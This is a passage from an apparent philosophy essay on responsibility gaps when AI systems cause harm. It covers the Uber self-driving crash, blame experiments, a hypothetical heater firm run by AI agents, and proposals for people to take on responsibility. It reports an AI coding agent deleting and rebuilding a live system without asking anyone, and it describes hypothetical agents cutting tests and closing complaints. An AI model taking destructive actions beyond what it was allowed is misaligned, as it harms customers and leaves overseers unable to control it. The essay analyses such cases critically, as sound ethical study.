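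A better argument in her favour is that few people can keep watching a machine that almost never needs them. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the camera recordings of what operators did. At the sentencing, NHPR reports, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Both could be right, because Vasquez was at fault for looking away and the people who designed her job were also at fault for relying on her to keep watching.

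Her sentence may even have been fair, since the fault of Uber's managers does not reduce hers. The problem was that the criminal case ended with her. So a moral crumple zone can exist without any responsibility gap. At Uber and at Three Mile Island, other people could have borne more of the blame, but in the heater firm there might be nobody besides Ana who could bear any of it.

### How people divide the blame

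Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether people blame a machine less when a human shares control with it. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the main driver failed to steer away from a pedestrian, the second driver failed to step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. For a machine, they rated either the car or the company behind it.

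The first study had 786 participants in the United States. The second had 779 and compared shared cars with cars that had only one driver. The table gives the average rating for the machine or its company, combining blame and causal responsibility.

| Who was driving | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| A machine, with a human to correct it | 57.2 | 59.5 |
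| A human, with a machine to correct it | 53.4 | 48.5 |

When a human and a machine shared a car and both made mistakes, participants in both studies blamed the human more, rating the human about 17 points higher than the machine. When only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine.

The difference was smaller in later versions, at about 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people who read similar articles. A difference that small is weak evidence that the public is eager to blame the human. Neither study included cars without a human, so neither could show whether a human's presence lowers blame for the company.

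The first two studies did show this. It is less clear that working with a machine makes people judge the human more harshly. Although appointing someone exposes her to blame she would otherwise have avoided, Awad and Levine trace the 17-point difference to lower ratings for the machine. The experiment by Lima and colleagues is better evidence of harsher judgment, since participants wanted more punishment for a supervisor when the story described the machine as supervised. Both effects may occur, but a human's presence seems especially useful to the company.

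Part of the reduction in the company's blame may be reasonable. A company that employs someone to correct its machine has taken a precaution, and it is less at fault than one that runs the machine with no check. But this is true only if the precaution is real. People who blame the heater firm less because it employed Ben, without asking what he could see in 72 seconds, are crediting it with a safeguard it never had.

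The experiments don't show whether people make this mistake. The human in the stories could have prevented the death but didn't, so she was closer to Vasquez than to Ben. A direct test would need a reviewer who could not have noticed the danger. The first two studies also date from 2017, long before AI agents ran shops. Awad and Levine suspect that people would respond similarly to doctors, judges and factory workers who share work with machines, but they tested only cars.

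In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was told to fix a defect in a tool that tracks customers' cloud costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Medsker and Virmani report in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. They see the engineer as a moral crumple zone, since no human could have stopped the agent once it had started.

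But the relevant control can come earlier. Amazon's description was partly fair if the engineer could have restricted the agent before giving it the task and had reason to expect trouble, but not if someone else had set the permissions. Either way, Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended that rule to AI agents, which was hardly a single user's fault.

Medsker and Virmani also argue that compulsory human review often works as a liability shield. The company can cite the review as a legal defence, and the reviewer takes the blame. They think real oversight requires that reviewers have information, time, and the ability to refuse, with the system itself enforcing the refusal. A written policy is not enough, because an agent may ignore it.

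### Reasons to name someone anyway

There is still good reason to put a particular person in charge, because someone who expects to be blamed has more reason to take care. In a shared house, for example, nobody may check the smoke alarm until the landlord assigns it to one tenant. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, recommend that small and medium-sized companies give every AI agent a human owner. A one-page charter would record the owner's name, what the agent may and may not do, and how to shut it down. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework.

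However, giving people something to lose helps only if they are able to take more care. Vasquez risked losing her job and being prosecuted, and she still looked away. One case can't show that such risks make no difference, but it is telling that after the crash Uber mostly made it easier for operators to pay attention. According to the NTSB, the company put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift.

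In their review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that reducing people to passive button-clicking erodes their awareness of what is going on. If that is right, threatening Ben with prison would mainly make him more anxious while he clicked. It might even make the firm more dangerous, because someone who will take the blame for every fire has a reason not to write down a complaint that would prove they knew about the danger.

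The other reason to name someone is that victims need a person or an organization to turn to. Medsker and Virmani want companies to designate a responsible legal person and to let those harmed see records of the incident. The tenants would benefit from both, even if nobody turned out to be at fault. But naming the organization can be enough. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him C$812, without anyone having to find an employee to blame.

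Neither reason shows that the person in the post deserves blame when something goes wrong. Suppose a town reduced theft by punishing thieves' brothers. The brothers would still be innocent. Likewise, if naming Ana made the heater firm safer, that would be a reason to name her, but it wouldn't show that she had done anything wrong if there were a fire. The law may also make whoever holds a post liable for certain harms without any fault, but this determines who must pay or answer in court, not who deserves blame.

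### A test for closing and relocating

To find out whether blaming someone would close a gap or relocate it, it helps to ask three things about her:

- **Control and knowledge:** Could she have prevented this particular harm, and did she know, or should she have known, about the danger?
- **Proportion:** Is the blame no greater than her own fault?
- **Title:** Would she still deserve the blame if she had the same powers, information and tasks but a different title, or none?

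The question about control and knowledge has to be about the harm that actually occurred. Almost everyone in a firm controls something and has neglected something, so an accuser who may choose any fault could find one in almost anyone. A night guard who falls asleep on the evening the accountant embezzles the pension fund has done something wrong, but he is not to blame for the missing pensions.

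Proportion matters because people can blame someone who is at fault and still blame her too much. The deserved part of the blame helps to close the responsibility gap, and the excess moves the gap elsewhere. Blaming one person too much is different from letting others off. A sentence that matched Vasquez's own carelessness would have been fair to her even though Uber's managers escaped, but one that also covered their decisions would have been unfair to her.

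A job often does make someone more blameworthy, and the question about titles allows for this. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is worse than a sunbather who does the same, because she had the task of watching the pool, the training to help and swimmers who relied on her. She would be just as guilty if her employer called her a leisure assistant. If a man's only connection with the pool is that his name is on its licence, ignoring his title leaves no reason to blame him. This question will usually give the same answer as the one about control and knowledge, but it helps to catch the mistake of assuming that someone must have known because she was head of safety.

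Even blame that passes the test may be too little to close the responsibility gap. For example, several people might each deserve only mild blame for a serious injury.

| | Control and knowledge | Proportion | Without the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Yes, because she could have watched the road | Yes, if people do not also blame her for Uber's decisions | Yes, since watching the road was her task |
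| Ana | No, unless she could have learned about the danger and made someone act | A mild criticism for asking too little would be fair | Very little would remain |
| Ben | He could withhold approval, but nothing he received showed the danger | Severe blame would be excessive | No, since his signature tells us nothing about what he could have noticed |
| Chloe | She had control, and perhaps should have known | Some blame would be fair, but not all that the burns seem to call for | Yes, for anyone who could halt the line and ask the same questions |

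Prosecuting Ana for the burns would move nearly all of the responsibility gap rather than close it. She may deserve criticism for holding a post whose duties she couldn't carry out, but she would deserve that criticism even in a year without fires. If she had instead thrown away a warning that Chloe would have acted on, people could blame her severely for the next fire without appealing to her position as a director.

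Ben is the most likely to look guilty. Suppose the office camera shows him approving the thermostat while watching football. Television stations would show the clip repeatedly, as they did with the footage of Vasquez looking down. He would deserve plenty of blame for neglecting his work. But an attentive reviewer with the same summary would also have approved the thermostat, so his inattention made no difference to the tenants. Vasquez's case was different, because investigators could say that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching.

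Ben's position is also unfair in another way. Medsker and Virmani point out that people like him absorb work as well as blame, because their corrections keep an automated system reliable while the system gets the credit. When Ben catches a bad decision, the firm's agents look a little more dependable, but he is blamed for any he misses.

Blaming Chloe would do the most to close the responsibility gap, because she could have halted the line and asked how the agents told misuse from a defect. But that power also makes her the easiest of the three to blame too much. Ana's prosecution is hard to defend once people know how little she could do, but an accusation against Chloe is partly true, so people may not look any further. The firm could dismiss Chloe, announce that it had held someone responsible, and let the agents keep closing complaints as before.

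## Can human members close a gap by agreeing to take responsibility?

Prosecuting Ana for the burns would relocate the responsibility gap, because she had so little control over the heaters. But perhaps it would make a difference if, when she became a director, she had signed an agreement to take responsibility for everything the heater firm does, whether or not she knows about it. People can take on other obligations just by saying so, as Ana would if she promised to water a neighbour's plants. Several philosophers have asked whether people can take on responsibility for machines in a similar way.

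### A blank cheque

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do, even if this agreement is her only connection to what they do. In return, she enjoys the prestige of her office.

Kiener (2022) explains in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* that a military commander would have to accept blame and punishment for anything the autonomous weapons did, and she could not keep her post if she refused. Champagne and Tonkens support this by comparing her to a patient who takes on responsibility for the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to someone who takes on new duties by accepting a job.

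Neither comparison shows that someone can become blameworthy just by agreeing to something. The patient gives up some of his right to complain if a known complication occurs, but nobody thinks he is to blame for it. A new lecturer acquires a duty to teach, and if she never turns up, her students can blame her for missing the lectures, but not for taking the job.

Kiener's objection is more general. People can blame the commander without any agreement if she was at fault, and an agreement can't make blame appropriate if she wasn't, just as nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring that they are one. He checks this against three accounts of blame, which treat it as a negative moral judgement, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer. On each account, blame implies that the person did wrong without justification or excuse. Kiener thinks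 the same is true of punishment, since a criminal conviction condemns the offender.

A defender of the blank cheque could reply that criminal courts sometimes convict people without proof of fault. Kiener answers that these offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on those who gain most from a dangerous activity. A commander convicted of killing surrendering soldiers would face severe stigma, and she is not the main beneficiary of the weapons. She agreed to the risk only when she took the post, and she could not have foreseen what she would be punished for. The army could treat her more fairly by letting her refuse responsibility in particular cases, but then she might refuse, and the gap would stay open.

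This seems right, but an undertaking can still indirectly change what someone deserves. If Chloe stopped reading complaints because Ana's undertaking led her to think Ana was reading them, Ana would be at fault for giving an assurance she knew she couldn't keep. She would be equally at fault if she had given the assurance informally and signed nothing.

### Agreeing to answer

Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable for harm, though not blameworthy, and that they can do this even after the harm has occurred. The volunteer comes to owe the victims an explanation. She may also owe them an apology, later visits to see how they are doing, and precautions against a repetition. His main argument extends the philosopher David Owens's account of promises:

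1. The power to make promises exists because it serves people's interests. It is good for us to control what others owe us, and good for others to be able to give us that control.
2. People who suffer harm have a similar interest in someone owing them an answer, which they can then demand or waive.
3. Those involved in the harm have an interest in being able to meet this need.
4. If nobody is answerable already, only someone who chooses to become answerable can meet it.
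5. So people have the power to make themselves answerable.

Kiener adds that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that gave people this power, since it helps victims and does not expose volunteers to blame or punishment.

Instead of taking responsibility, Chloe could simply promise the tenants a full account of the fire, a monthly visit and a better test plan, and they would then have a right to all three. Kiener would probably reply that a promise would not enable her to give a real apology. He holds that a real apology admits responsibility, so a person who is not responsible can only express regret. But if declaring "I take responsibility" cannot make someone deserve blame, it is not obvious why it should make her apology real.

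The best reply is that an apology needs a connection to the harm, and that a connection too weak to make a person answerable by itself can still be strong enough to let her choose to be answerable. This fits Kiener's view that only people involved in developing or using the AI system can take responsibility in this way. He thinks their offer to do so is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more their contribution mattered. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victims or seem to be distracting them from someone else.

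Chloe would qualify easily, and so would Ben if he approved the thermostat. The firm is likely to ask Ana first because she is its registered director, but her involvement is mostly paperwork and she has the least to offer the tenants.

In his later article on responsibility and AI, Kiener argues that many people are already responsible for such harms, so Chloe would not need to volunteer. A volunteer could still be useful, because the victims would then know whom to ask. Kiener suggests in the earlier paper that one person might take over responsibility from a group in which it is unclear whether anyone has more than a marginal share.

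Trystan Goetze reached a related conclusion in 2022 by a different argument. He argued that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm done by the autonomous systems they design, even when they are not to blame, because they are morally entangled with what they have made. Similarly, a mother whose toddler breaks a neighbour's vase didn't break it herself, but it would be strange for her to behave like a passer-by. This argument applies to the developers of the AI model and perhaps to the firm's founders, but it is a poor reason to ask Ana to take responsibility, since she made neither the agents nor the firm.

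Kiener believes that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty, for instance when the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully do so. Otherwise it is optional, and he accepts that the gap may narrow only a little. To ensure more reliably that someone takes responsibility, employers could require people in certain posts to agree in advance to be answerable. This is easier to defend than requiring an open-ended commitment to accept punishment, because giving an honest explanation is a much lighter burden than serving a prison sentence.

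### Sharing the burden

A single volunteer may be unable to do everything the victims need. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, therefore propose dividing the work. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, and nobody can see how it reached this result. He trusts the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

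Lang and colleagues find four gaps in such cases and assign each to the people best placed to take it on:

| Gap | What is missing | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foreseeing where the system will go wrong and guarding against it | The developers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Explaining the system's result to the patient or family | The hospital and its staff |
| Retrospective | Making up for the harm | The hospital and its staff |
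| Corrective | Preventing the same error in future | The developers and their companies |

The radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on a system that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused her serious harm, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty to protect her health. The hospital might contribute to her costs, and the developers would use the error to improve the system. Taking responsibility in these ways would not make any of them deserve blame.

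Lang and colleagues nevertheless use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to argue that it would be wrong for the hospital and the developers to do nothing. Supererogatory acts go beyond duty, so people can normally decline them without doing wrong. In a forced case, the only alternative to an especially praiseworthy act is a wrong one, although nobody could blame the person for choosing it. Lang and colleagues think the hospital and the developers face this choice because they all decided to use or sell a system whose errors they knew nobody would be able to explain.

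This may seem to trap the radiologist, who ought to trust the more accurate system but then has to take responsibility for having trusted it. Lang and colleagues reply that morality is sometimes this harsh and that sharing the responsibility makes it easier to bear.

A harder problem is that volunteering doesn't give anyone the missing knowledge. They say the explanatory gap exists because nobody can explain the system's result. If so, the radiologist still can't explain it after he agrees to take responsibility. His apology explains why he trusted the system, which he could have explained without volunteering. Chloe would face the same limit if the logs didn't show why the agents cut the tests.

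The proposal also works better for a hospital than for the heater firm, where the founders, rather than Ben or Chloe, knowingly chose to use AI agents. The founders might be glad to let their staff volunteer to take responsibility in their place.

### Transferring a debt

Debts are easier to transfer than blame. If a father guarantees his daughter's loan and she doesn't repay it, he owes the bank money, but she is the one who failed to pay. List suggests a similar arrangement for AI systems that work in high-stakes settings but aren't fit to bear responsibility themselves. Regulators would permit these systems only if legal representatives took over full responsibility for them. The representatives might need assets, financial guarantees or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Another of his options is to make owners or operators liable for any harm the system does, even if they took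 every care. He expects this to encourage safer systems.

| Proposal | Who takes responsibility | What they come to owe | Does this make blame deserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne and Tonkens | A commander or other person of high standing, in advance | Submission to blame and punishment | They think so, but Kiener's objection suggests not |
| Kiener | Someone involved in developing or using the system, before or after the harm | An explanation, and perhaps an apology, continued concern and precautions | No |
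| Lang and colleagues | Hospitals, clinicians and developers together | Each a part of the explanation, repair and prevention | No |
| List | Legal representatives, owners or operators, in advance | Fines and compensation | No, since they may owe money without any fault |

A transfer of liability protects victims only to the extent that whoever takes it on can pay. Suppose a serious heater fire has a one in a hundred chance of happening each year and would cost £1 million, which averages £10,000 a year. An insurer that covers hundreds of firms can take on this risk for a little more than that, but one fire would bankrupt Ana and leave most of the tenants' costs unpaid.

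### Unwilling, paid and uninformed volunteers

Ana may have signed only because the firm would have replaced her if she had refused. That doesn't necessarily make her consent worthless, since people accept many unpleasant duties for a salary. A nurse who would rather not work nights can still agree to do so. However, the worse the terms are, the less a signature justifies them. Ana's need for the job is a poor reason to send her to prison for an agent's mistake, but it seems fair to require her to meet injured customers and answer their questions honestly.

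Paying Ana more doesn't solve the problem either. Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024) discusses a case from Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith in which a large company contaminates a water supply and asks an after-hours cleaner, who had nothing to do with it, to resign and make a big charitable donation on the company's behalf. Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith accept that the cleaner should be free to do this in exchange for generous compensation. Da Silva doesn't share their intuition, and he points out that the cleaner couldn't apologise for the contamination.

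The company can pay the cleaner to take on a burden, but paying him doesn't make him guilty. If the donation pays for clean water, the town benefits, and it may not matter much whose name is on the cheque. But if the cleaner resigns and the company claims that the culprit has resigned, it is lying, however well it paid him. Likewise, a large salary for taking the blame would make Ana a willing moral crumple zone, and the tenants would be no closer to finding anyone who deserved the blame.

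The breadth of Ana's undertaking is also a problem. Patients can consent to an operation because a doctor can tell them roughly what might go wrong. Nobody could tell Ana this about 58 agents that make hundreds of decisions a day. She could instead sign for one product at a time, after reading its test results, and withdraw if the agents changed the design. She would then know what she was agreeing to, but she would also be close to having the knowledge and control that can make a person blameworthy without any undertaking.

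Finally, the tenants may want the wrongdoer rather than a substitute. If a wrongdoer exists, they are right to refuse a volunteer, and the firm should not present one until somebody has investigated. If Chloe had hidden the complaints, Ana's apology would only help Chloe get away with it. But if there is a gap, no wrongdoer is available, and the choice is between a volunteer and nobody. Kiener thinks it also matters that victims can release a volunteer from what she owes, because this gives them an active part in what happens after the harm. By the same reasoning, the tenants should be free to refuse Ana's offer.

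### Gaps worth leaving open

These proposals assume that a responsibility gap is worth closing. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) questions that assumption by asking what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility.

Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are valuable. He was thinking of tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and every option involves a serious moral loss. People can deny that the choice is tragic, accept responsibility for it, or delegate it to someone or something else. Da Silva illustrates delegation with a hospital that can treat only one of two patients. The hospital follows the recommendation of an AI system built for such decisions, and one patient goes without needed care. As Da Silva reports, Danaher thinks delegation is psychologically attractive and can shift the burden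 to those better able to bear it.

The system spares a doctor real distress over turning a patient away, and the hospital can still answer for its decision to use the system. But nobody at the heater firm faced a tragic choice. The agents could have kept the more expensive thermostat, and the worst result would have been a smaller profit.

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps can be welcome even when no tragic choice is involved. They think it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, whether or not she feels guilty. This gives us at least some reason to leave decisions with a high risk of wrongdoing to machines. If a safety manager would have made the same mistake as the agents, it is better for her that the agents made it. This is a fair point, but the benefit to her matters little compared with the tenants' burns.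 The argument also counts against putting humans in an AI-run firm merely so that someone can be guilty.

Da Silva takes a position between closing every gap and tolerating them all. By "filling" a gap he means that someone who is not fully responsible does what a responsible person would have had to do, such as apologise or pay compensation. This can help victims without making anyone deserve blame, so a filled gap may not be a closed one. Since filling a gap imposes costs on people who don't strictly deserve them, he thinks we should do it only if six conditions hold:

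1. **The harm is not trivial.** If a pricing tool occasionally overcharges people by a dollar for a film, arranging refunds and apologies would cost more than it is worth.
2. **The gap is unavoidable, or there is good reason to allow it.** An AI system that detects lung cancer early may save many lives and sometimes be wrong with nobody to blame. Banning it to avoid the gap would be a mistake.
3. **Someone can do something about the harm.** An apology is no use from a person who can't give one, and neither is a debt that nobody can pay.
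4. **Doing so serves a purpose of responsibility.** Compensation or an explanation might qualify, but a bare desire to see someone suffer does not, and neither does the hope of making people more careful.
5. **There is a particular person or organization whom others can fairly ask to do it.**
6. **There is no acceptable alternative.** If an insurance scheme can pay victims without holding anyone responsible, that is better than finding a volunteer.

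The fourth condition concerns only who should bear the cost of a harm that has already happened, so it doesn't stop a firm from putting someone in charge so that people take more care.

### What Ana's signature achieves

Ana's undertaking covers blame, money, explanations and apologies, and Da Silva's conditions give different results for each. The burns are clearly serious enough to meet the first condition. It is doubtful that the second is met, because the firm could have avoided the gap by sending Chloe the complaints. But Da Silva allows that a gap can no longer be avoided once it has arisen, and that we can then use the other conditions as a guide.

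| What the tenants might get from Ana | Can she provide it? | Can they fairly ask her for it? | Is there a better source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | No, because her signature does not put her at fault | No | Perhaps the firm, if it can be blameworthy |
| Compensation | Only as far as her savings go | No, since others made most of the profit | The firm's funds or its insurance |
| An explanation | Only if the agents' logs are complete | Yes, as someone who can get hold of the logs | Chloe, for the decisions she made herself |
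| An apology | Perhaps for the firm, but hardly for herself | Yes, if she speaks as its director | Chloe, who contributed to the burns |

Two of Da Silva's examples come close to Ana's situation. In one, a ship sinks, and the company places full responsibility on a low-paid middle manager who has little work but whose complicated job description makes him responsible for every crash. In the other, a team of physician-programmers develops a valuable diagnostic tool that sometimes produces false positives, and the government allows it on the market only if one member accepts responsibility for all the resulting harm. Da Silva thinks this arrangement is unjust, even though that member helped build the tool, because many people benefit while one bears the risks. Ana's undertaking has the defects of both examples, since her post gives her almost nothing to do with the heaters and most of the money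 they earn goes to other people.

Ana could reasonably sign a much narrower agreement, promising to meet anyone injured by a heater, get them the firm's records within a week, press the insurer to pay, and tell them what the firm has changed since. She could do all of this without understanding thermostats, and it would help the tenants more than sending a director to prison. If she then ignored their letters, they could fairly blame her for that, though still not for the burns.
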